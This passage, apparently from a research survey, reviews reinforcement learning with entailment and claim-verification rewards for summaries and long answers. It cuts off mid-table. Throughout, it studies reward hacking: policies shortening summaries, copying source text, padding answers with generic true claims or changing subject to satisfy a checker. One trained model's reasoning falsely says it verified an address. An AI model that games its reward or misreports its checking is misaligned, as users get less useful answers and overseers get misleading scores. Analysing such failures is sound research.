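The highest possible value of $\log p$ is 0, for a summary that the classifier accepts with certainty. At the exact optimum, training would multiply each summary's probability under the anchor model by $p^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, before rescaling. The researchers settled on $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which give exponents of 9 and 4. Relative to a summary that the classifier accepts with certainty, one with $p = 0.5$ would become 512 times less likely at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 16 times less likely at $\alpha = 0.2$. Two summaries with the same $p$ would keep the same relative probabilities as under the anchor model. In theory, the reward therefore turns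 the policy into something like the supervised model with the rejected summaries filtered out.

The two settings also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampled summaries are. Roit and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.3 with $\alpha = 0.2$. In their ablations, a higher temperature and a lower $\alpha$ each raised entailment and lowered ROUGE, so the differences between the two settings don't come from the penalty alone.

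### Results for the large model

For 100 test articles, three raters answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary: whether it was comprehensible, whether the article supported everything in it (attribution), whether it captured the main idea (salience), and whether it included only key information (conciseness). The classifier's figures cover the whole test set.

| Summaries | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Main idea | Concise | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
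|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised on filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reinforced, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reinforced, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| XSum references | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

The share of supported summaries doubled with the lighter penalty. The 95% confidence intervals extend about five or six points on either side of the estimates, so the improvement is far larger than sampling error. Nearly all the summaries remained comprehensible.

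The filtered model is a useful comparison because it relied on the same classifier. The researchers removed the 40% of training references that the classifier rejected and imitated the rest. Its attribution was only four points above the supervised model's, which is within the margin of error. Many of the references it kept were probably still unsupported, since the classifier accepted 60% of the training references and the raters accepted 23.6% of those they saw. (That 23.6% agrees closely with what Maynez and colleagues found.)

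ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points, but this is weak evidence of lower quality because the references are so poor. A summary loses overlap with the reference whenever it leaves out something the journalist added.

The score on Q², a metric that was not part of the reward, also improved, from 41.1 to 54.8. Q² generates questions about a summary and compares the answers with those it gets from the article.

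On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries, the classifier already classified 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries as entailed, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. Much of the gain on XSum may therefore have come from correcting what the model had learned from reference summaries that diverge from their articles.

### What the classifier accepted and the raters rejected

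The classifier's acceptance rate was 37 points above the raters' before reinforcement learning and 38 points above it afterwards. Both rates rose by about 30 points, so the increase in the classifier's rate was not reward hacking.

But the remaining errors are harder for this reward to fix. Before reinforcement, the raters rejected 72.7% of summaries and the classifier rejected 36.1%, so the classifier could have caught at most half of the faulty ones. Afterwards, the raters rejected 43.4% and the classifier only 5.3%. If the 100 articles are typical of the test set, the classifier accepted at least 38% of summaries that the raters rejected, as a share of all summaries. More training on the same reward would have given the model little incentive to remove those errors.

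Part of the gap comes from different standards. The raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation, while the classifier counted a summary as entailed once the predicted probability of entailment passed 0.5. The raters also disagreed among themselves about attribution on 40% of the examples.

Roit and colleagues then inspected the errors of the model with the lighter penalty. By majority vote, 39 of its 100 summaries were unsupported. Twenty-eight of these made a local addition, mostly a personal name, number, place or role. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. Five other summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

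The classifier had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on stored knowledge as well as the article. If so, the reward was partly for factuality rather than faithfulness. The policy and the classifier came from the same family of pretrained models, so they may well have shared many associations between names and jobs.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested a language-model judge for the same fault. They gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contradict known facts. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false one that the altered article supported. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The effect was small, but the altered articles openly contradicted the unsupported claims. A judge may be more likely to accept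 an unsupported claim, such as one about someone's job, when the article doesn't mention the subject.

### How the smallest model cut its summaries in half

Roit and colleagues also trained all three sizes with identical settings, at $\alpha = 0.2$. Entailment rose substantially at every size. Summary length barely changed for the two larger models, but the 220-million-parameter model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. This is reward hacking, because a shorter summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. It happened even though the classifier, which had 11 billion parameters in every run, was fifty times the size of the policy.

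The paper offers two possible explanations. A larger policy may generalise better and so satisfy both the entailment reward and the penalty. Alternatively, the larger anchor model may be better at recognising uninformative summaries and give them lower probabilities, which raises the penalty for writing them.

A small calculation shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose that stopping a summary halfway raises its entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.95. At $\alpha = 0.2$, this adds $0.8 \log(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.51$ to the reward. If the anchor model stops at that point 10% of the time, a policy that always stops there incurs a penalty of $0.2 \log 10 \approx 0.46$, so stopping early increases the total reward. If the anchor model stops there only 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.92, which exceeds the gain.

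The researchers always changed the size of the policy and the anchor model together, so they didn't test the explanations separately. Training the small policy against a large anchor model would help to distinguish the explanations.

Size wasn't the only factor either, because two small models avoided the collapse. In the main results, one trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ shortened its summaries only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens. The raters found 38.3% of the summaries from the other, trained at $\alpha = 0.2$, supported and 64.3% true to the main idea. Roit and colleagues don't explain why these two models didn't collapse.

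### When is leaving something out honest?

Removing a detail can't make a summary less entailed. Suppose a summary contains five details, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported. The chance that all five are supported is 0.59, and it rises to 0.66 if the summary drops one. With an ideal classifier, $\log p$ would rise by 0.105 for each detail dropped. Adding a detail would never raise it, even if the article states that detail outright. Only the penalty for moving away from the anchor model, which learned to write details, encourages the policy to keep them.

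A policy can correct a summary by leaving out details that the article doesn't support. It can also leave out supported details that a reader would want, because a shorter summary is safer. The reward doesn't distinguish this evasion from a correction.

Roit and colleagues looked at how individual summaries changed, using the large model with $\alpha = 0.2$. They took 200 articles, generated a summary of each at every 4,000 training steps, and found 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed from one checkpoint to the next. Most changed from "not entailed" to "entailed". A single case could involve several kinds of change:

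- 27 omitted a detail, such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest.
- 16 changed the claim. In one, an official first said that the militant group Boko Haram was no longer a threat, and later denied that it was behind a mosque attack.
- 13 used a broader description. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".
- 8 replaced a person or thing with another.

The omissions look like genuine corrections, since the classifier usually rejected the summary with the detail and accepted it without. But the researchers sampled only cases where the verdict changed, so they would miss evasion in which the policy drops a supported detail from a summary that the classifier already accepts.

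None of the four questions put to the human raters asked whether a useful detail was missing either, and the conciseness question favours summaries with fewer details. Still, there is some reason to think that correction was the main effect for the large model. More of its summaries captured the main idea, and they were only four tokens shorter on average, which is less than the length of one invented phrase. In the paper's opening example, the supervised model wrote that a company's profits had fallen "for the second year in a row", which the article didn't support. Checking each dropped detail against the article would test this directly.

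Some newer rewards make omission costly by including recall. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser that compresses an agent's history into a short memory. The method masks blocks of the history and reconstructs them with the help of the summary. A language-model judge then gives each reconstructed block $i$ a precision $p_i$, the share of its content that the original block supports, and a recall $r_i$, the share of the original block that it recovers. The reward for a summary $S$ is

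$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of masked blocks, $|S|$ the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. Leaving something out now saves length but can reduce recall. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also balances precision and recall, by rewarding their harmonic mean over topics along with a suitable length.

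Rewarding informativeness alone causes the opposite problem. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a model to write summaries that help predict information a later task will need. They argue that the model can satisfy this objective by inventing plausible text that fits the task, so they add a reward for keeping the summary tied to what the model has observed.

### Entailment rewards on newer models

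The doubling in attribution dates from 2023 and comes from models trained on XSum's reference summaries. Current models are more faithful to begin with. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) measured XSum summaries with AlignScore, a learned consistency metric. BART, an older summariser trained on the references, scored 61.9, while LLaMA-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model given only a prompt, scored 86.1. Preference learning then raised BART's score by 24.7 points and LLaMA's by 2.6.

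They did not use a metric directly as the reward. In early trials, doing so worked only with both a large model and a large metric. Otherwise, the model often lost abilities it already had. This agrees with the collapse of the small T5 model, although they give no figures.

Instead, they generated two similar summaries of each article and scored them with two metrics that need little compute, one based on entailment and one on similarity to the article. They kept only the pairs in which the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then trained on this fixed set of pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. The two summaries in a pair differed very little, so a general bias towards some style or length had less influence on the labels.

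AlignScore rose for all four models on both XSum and TL;DR, but in seven of the eight comparisons GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries from before this training overall. When Ye and colleagues asked it why, they found that the summaries it preferred contained more detail, while the trained models had learned to reduce the risk of errors by leaving details out. They regard some of those details as unnecessary. GPT-4o-mini's preference is also only weak evidence of what readers want.

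Small classifiers also have cruder weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace appended phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to existing summaries. This raised the scores of several learned metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error. One of these metrics was MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against a document. In a hand-picked example, its score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The added phrases barely changed the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores.

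No one trained a policy in that experiment. Training can reinforce such a phrase only if the policy samples it, and an ordinary anchor model rarely ends a summary that way. A policy would discover copying from the source much more easily.

### Copying from the source

Roit and colleagues measured copying in two ways. Coverage is the share of a summary's tokens that also occur in the article, and density is roughly the average length of the copied stretches. A summary consisting of one copied 20-word sentence would have a coverage of 100% and a density of about 20. With the lighter penalty, the large model's coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but its density only rose from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model used more of the article's words without copying its sentences. Removing invented details would explain some of the increase in coverage, since the words in those details are often not in the article.

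The anchor model probably helped to prevent copying, because the XSum references rarely copy and the penalty kept the policy close to a model trained on them. The classifier alone would not have discouraged copying. Fact-checking models also tend to give copied text higher scores. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used MiniCheck to compare several ways of summarising retrieved documents. Summaries made of extracted sentences had the highest faithfulness scores, while newly worded ones had the highest ROUGE-L against the reference answers.

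In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of the fact-checker MiniCheck classified as supported. This task differs from summarising but has the same incentive. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses the same calculation to evaluate summaries, but it applies an entailment model during generation instead of training on it.

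Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that the model copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Copying raises the reward whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones. In one dataset, human labelers found 12.2% of self-written sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without getting any better at writing supported sentences of its own.

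Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, with GRPO and tried two common defences. The results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, were:

| Training | Reward | Correct short answers included | Answer length in words | Words copied | Questions declined | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
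| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |

An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Plain GRPO reached an almost perfect reward with short, mostly copied answers that contained fewer of the correct facts. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, as it seems to have done in the T5 experiments, but the model declined to answer more than twice as many questions. A penalty on copying sharply reduced it, but the model then declined to answer most questions.

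GRPO makes this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues estimated from untrained models' answers that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones the models wrote themselves would become more probable.

The proposed alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence scores zero if it is empty, unsupported or copied, where copied means that at least half its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more. Any other sentence scores higher when the checker is more confident, and its advantage comes from comparing it with all the sentences sampled for the same question.

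Across four models and five datasets, the method reduced the share of unsupported self-written sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge that was not used in training. The answers also contained a median of 46% more supported self-written sentences. On one model and dataset, human annotators also found a decrease in unsupported sentences, from 33.2% to 24.8%. The method averaged 90.6% on the original faithfulness reward, below the 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty, but two language-model judges preferred the method's answers.

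Its copying test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies than in the original models' answers in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They also note that verbatim quotation is desirable in some applications, where the ordinary faithfulness reward already works.

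## Long answers rewarded claim by claim

A summarisation prompt includes the source, but a question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" does not, so a model without a search tool must answer from what it learned in training. A verifier can still check the answer by retrieving a source after the model has written it. The reward then measures factuality rather than faithfulness to a source in the prompt.

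In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, trained a model on a reward of this kind. The lead author, Xilun Chen, is not the Chen of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward starts from the claim counts of VeriScore, an existing metric.

### How VeriScore checks an answer

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a metric designed for answers that mix checkable facts with advice, opinions and examples. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims in each, skipping anything that nobody could look up. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever names, dates and places a reader needs to identify it. The model is also given the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name.

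The program then turns each claim into a Google query and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. A second model decides whether the results support every part of the claim.

Song and colleagues began with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Human annotators judged 320 claims against the search results and found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted, so the metric merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. One example is the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both, and Song and colleagues found no evidence either way after a longer search.

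As a reward, this verdict discourages false claims, but it also discourages true ones that are hard to look up. (The next case, which penalises only contradictions, avoids the second effect.)

### Saying less, or saying something else

The simplest score is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer can get perfect precision by making one safe claim, so the reward encourages the model to say less. The same incentive led the smallest T5 model to halve the length of its summaries.

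The other way to raise the score is to change the subject, which can work when the metric retrieves its own evidence. A summary is checked against its source article, so a true statement about something else fails. VeriScore searches for evidence on each claim, so it still finds matching evidence when a model changes the subject. SAFE, an earlier metric, had a separate step to filter out irrelevant claims before checking them. Song and colleagues left this step out of VeriScore because it was slow and discarded verifiable claims. That does little harm when the metric compares models that mostly answer the question, but nothing in the score discourages a policy from going off topic during training.

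In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but almost none of it was about Wildes. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model would answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

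### A reward with three parts

Let $F$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the total number of claims. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} \;+\; \lambda \log(1+F) \;+\; \mu\,W.$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the base model (the model before any of this training) and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

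The judge is the base model. It reads the question and the new answer, writes its own answer, and picks the better of the two. It is told to ignore length and not to check facts, so $W$ should reflect relevance and general quality.

The paper tests $\lambda$ at 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and $\mu$ at 0 and 0.1. Its main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so the headline results come from a reward without the detail term.

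In a hypothetical example, a judge evaluates three answers to the same question. Answer A makes one claim, which is supported. Answer B makes 50 claims about the right subject, of which 40 are supported. Answer C makes 50 supported claims about something else. The judge prefers B to the base model's answer and rejects A and C.

| Answer | F/T | F/(T+1) | log(1+F) | W | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
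|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| B: 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.784 | 3.714 | 1 | 0.884 | 0.921 | 1.256 |
| C: 50 of 50, off topic | 1.00 | 0.980 | 3.932 | 0 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.374 |

Plain precision ranks A above B. Adding 1 to the denominator is enough to reverse that order, because it halves the score of a one-claim answer and barely changes the score of a long one. The detail term widens B's lead by 0.03 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and by 0.30 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

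C gets the highest reward at all three settings. Only the relevance term favours B over C, and a win there adds 0.1, which is less than C's lead of 0.196 on the first term. For B to overtake C, $\mu$ would have to be about 0.2 or more. With the main model's weights, B would need 45 supported claims out of 50.

The reward can still work in practice, because an ordinary model rarely writes fifty true claims about the wrong subject. When answers have similar precision, a bonus equal to five claims in fifty can decide how they rank. But if the policy ever sampled an answer like C, training would reinforce it.

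The formula also determines when adding a claim raises the expected reward. At $\lambda = 0$, an extra claim raises the expected value of the first term if its chance of being supported is higher than the current $F/(T+1)$, which is 78% for B. A model that is unsure of a date scores better by leaving it out. A general remark that is almost certain to be supported nearly always raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader. The threshold for B falls to 77% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 70% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

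### Training

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first tried to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but a language model couldn't classify them reliably. Instead, they had Llama 4 generate roughly 7,000 new questions, using examples from WildChat and LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers. Typical questions are how credit card interest is calculated and what a DNS resolver does.

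The researchers used about 3,000 questions for a first stage of supervised training. The base model wrote ten answers to each question, reasoning before each answer, and the researchers trained it on the answer with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO, sampling four answers per question and leaving out the two normalisations that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticised.

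VeriScore checks only the final answer, so it doesn't catch false claims in the reasoning. In a sample about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model writes in its reasoning that it has verified the address before, although it could not look anything up.

### Results

The tests used six long-answer benchmarks, including LongFact questions not used as examples, requests for biographies, and Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people. The figures below are averages over all six. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the base model's.

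| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
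| GRPO, precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model's share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Its answers had 23% more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones, and GPT-4o picked them slightly more than half the time.

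The supervised stage accounts for 10.9 points of the 23.1-point gain in precision. It also cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, because choosing the most precise of ten answers favours cautious ones, which make fewer claims. GRPO then added the other 12.2 points and more than restored the lost detail.

Chen and colleagues report that rewarding factuality alone led their models to write much shorter answers. Their ablation doesn't show this, since the model trained only on the first term made more supported claims than the base model. The added 1 in the denominator may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't include a run without it.

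In the ablation, rewarding precision alone lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, to 43.5%. Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5% and the number of supported claims to 38.3, but the win rate dropped further, to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. This model had the lowest win rate, yet a developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen it for its precision.

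Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points, while it lowered precision by only 1.6 points and reduced supported claims by one per answer. With a strong detail term ($\lambda = 0.1$), the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the base model, but its win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

The main model may still be straying from the question on one benchmark, Factory-Hard, though the averages don't show it. Precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the win rate was 47.1%, the lowest of the six benchmarks. GRPO scored the model's answers but gave it no new facts, so either the base model had left out much of what it knew, or the trained model filled its answers with easier statements. The low win rate fits the second explanation, but the paper doesn't test it.

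In the sample answers on Bellevue Hospital, the base model gave a precise founding date, a founder and a number of annual emergency visits. Chen and colleagues list such details among its hallucinations. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits, and added the street address. It also wrote that the hospital, like many others, played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is true of almost any large hospital.

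### Preference pairs matched for length

Before this work, researchers mostly used offline preference training to make long answers more factual. Chen and colleagues ran a version of it with DPO for comparison. They sampled ten answers to each question, scored them with VeriScore, and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, as long as that difference was more than 0.1.

They also required the two lengths, $l_c$ for the chosen answer and $l_r$ for the rejected one, to satisfy

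$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1.$$

If the rejected answer has 400 words, the chosen one must have between 360 and 440. Without this condition, the more factual answer in a pair would usually be shorter, because it lacks the false statements, and DPO would train the model to write short answers. About 3,700 pairs met both conditions.

The matching seems to have worked, because supported claims rose from 17.5 after the supervised stage to 25.7. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with GRPO, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Two answers of equal length can differ in how much relevant information they contain, and the selection of pairs didn't account for that.

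Chen and colleagues credit the main model's better win rate to both the fuller reward and training on fresh samples. The ablation gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. GRPO on precision alone, which like DPO had no relevance signal, won 43.5% of comparisons, 5.7 points more than DPO. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so most of the advantage over DPO came from the fuller reward. A DPO run on pairs that the judge had also screened for relevance would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

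### Making the verifier fast enough

Scoring every sampled answer this way is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for an average answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify, which take about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues put the time at two minutes. At that rate, checking 16,000 answers (four for each of 4,000 questions) one after another would take about 22 days.

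Most of that time is waiting. A sentence's claims don't depend on the verdicts for earlier sentences, so Chen and colleagues sent all the extraction calls in one batch, ran the searches in parallel, and batched the verification calls too. This cut the average to under five seconds per answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports a similar speedup in its own timing of VeriScore, from 234.5 seconds in series to 10.9 in parallel.

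Parallel calls save time but not computation. The verifier used eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as training used, with eight more to generate the answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* also reports about 33 searches per answer. At that rate, 16,000 answers would require roughly half a million Google queries.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass, which made scoring 6.6 times faster. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's for ranking systems but only 0.80 for individual answers, and GRPO depends on the scores of individual answers.

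### How independent are the tests?

The training verifier used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and check claims. For the final tests, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, with two smaller models that Song and colleagues had fine-tuned for the same two tasks. If the policy had only learned wording that exploited the Llama model's errors, the gains should have shrunk or disappeared under the other models. The gain was still 23 points, so such errors are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

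Changing the models doesn't rule out weaknesses shared by both versions of the metric. Both search Google and count inconclusive claims as unsupported, and neither checks whether a claim is relevant. A policy that replaced explanations with short encyclopaedic statements would score higher on both. Song and colleagues found that claims about causes or connections often fail because no single snippet states the connection. Part of the fall in measured hallucination could therefore come from the policy dropping true claims of this kind, which neither version would detect.

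Relevance had a more independent check. The 8-billion-parameter base model judged it in training, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model with a different prompt, judged it in testing. The improvement held under GPT-4o, so the policy did more than exploit the small judge's quirks. But a win rate is a poor measure of factual accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of its non-reasoning counterpart Qwen-2.5-32B in 68.0% of cases, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower.

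Humans did not check the trained model's answers. Human annotators had validated VeriScore in 2024, but on outputs from models that were not trained against it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the metric, and say human checking was too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of the base and trained models would cost $800. Even a sample that small could show whether the added claims were true and whether they answered the question.

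### A second team's results

The best outside evidence comes from *Only Say What You Know* (2026), in which Luo, Peng and colleagues trained five models with this reward as a baseline for their own method. They tested the models on five benchmarks with VeriScore, this time using GPT-5 to extract and check the claims. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for the benchmark, capped at 100%.

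| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

The large gain in precision did not recur, even on the model that Chen and colleagues used. The two Llama models made more supported claims without becoming more precise, and the Qwen models, which could already reason before answering, changed little. On the difficult Factory questions, Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1% while its recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%.

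Luo and colleagues' experiment isn't an exact replication. They don't state their values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and a large $\lambda$ would favour recall over precision. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune this one. Their long-answer benchmarks don't measure relevance, so the extra claims could be useful detail or irrelevant facts.

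## Long answers rewarded only if nothing is contradicted

Xilun Chen's team gave their model partial credit for every supported claim, so it could increase its reward by adding safe claims that readers didn't need. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Tong Chen and colleagues, instead uses an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer receives 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise.

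### How the reward works

The training prompts came from WildChat, which pairs each prompt with a chatbot's response. The researchers kept prompts whose responses contained checkable facts, searched Google with the text of each response, and saved up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a keyword search picks the eight saved passages that best match the model's new answer. The verifier, a general model called Qwen3-32B, then takes the question, answer and passages together and returns one verdict. Scoring is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the verifier doesn't split the answer into claims.

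The paper calls an answer correct if evidence supports everything in it, but the verifier applies a weaker test. Under its instructions, an answer that contains information missing from the passages still gets a 1, as long as the answer doesn't contradict them, and omissions don't count as errors. Here is how five invented answers would score.

| Answer | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims not mentioned in the passages | Binary reward | Share supported |
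|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One error | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Ten errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mostly uncheckable | 5 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Chen and colleagues expect this reward to resist hacking because changing style alone earns no reward. Suppose a model adds ten trivially true claims to the answer with one error. The share of supported claims rises from 0.95 to 0.97, so a continuous reward reinforces the padding, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes the error.

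That argument is sound for padding, but it doesn't cover the fourth row. An answer made mostly of claims that the passages don't mention gets the full reward, and a policy can produce more of these claims by moving away from what the saved pages discuss. Those pages came from a search based on an older response to the same prompt, so they are most likely to cover the points that response made.

The all-or-nothing rule also favours shorter answers, as the entailment reward did for summaries. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with 20 claims passes 12% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 35% of the time. The expected share of uncontradicted claims is 90% in both cases, so cutting claims at random would not raise the expected value of a reward based on that share.

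The incentive to drop a claim is strongest when the claim is doubtful. Dropping a claim that has an even chance of being contradicted doubles the answer's chance of passing, while dropping one that is 99% safe raises it by only 1%. A model that can identify its doubtful claims should therefore drop those first.

### When every answer in a group fails

Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and trained with GRPO. If one answer passes and seven fail, the passing answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failing answer gets −0.38. An answer with one error in 20 claims gets the same −0.38 as an answer with ten errors, and that negative advantage also applies to its 19 correct claims.

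If all eight answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty acts. With 20 claims per answer and a 90% chance that each claim passes, this happens in about 35% of groups. At 80%, it happens in 91%. A continuous reward would still rank those answers.

So the model learns least from the prompts on which it makes the most errors, until it samples an answer short or cautious enough to pass. That answer then gets a large advantage, so brevity and admissions of ignorance are likely to be among the first things the model learns on hard prompts.

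If the search returns irrelevant passages, the verifier finds no contradictions in any of the eight answers. All eight then get the same reward, so the group has no effect on training, which is better than adding noise.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

The paper's introduction gives a drop in the long-form hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%, while its results section gives a baseline of 61.9%. The introduction's figures come from one benchmark, Biography, which asks for accounts of people's lives. The 61.9% baseline is the average of Biography and WildHallucinations, which asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure.

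| Qwen3-8B | Biography | WildHallucinations | Long-form average | Short-answer average | AlpacaEval | Ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
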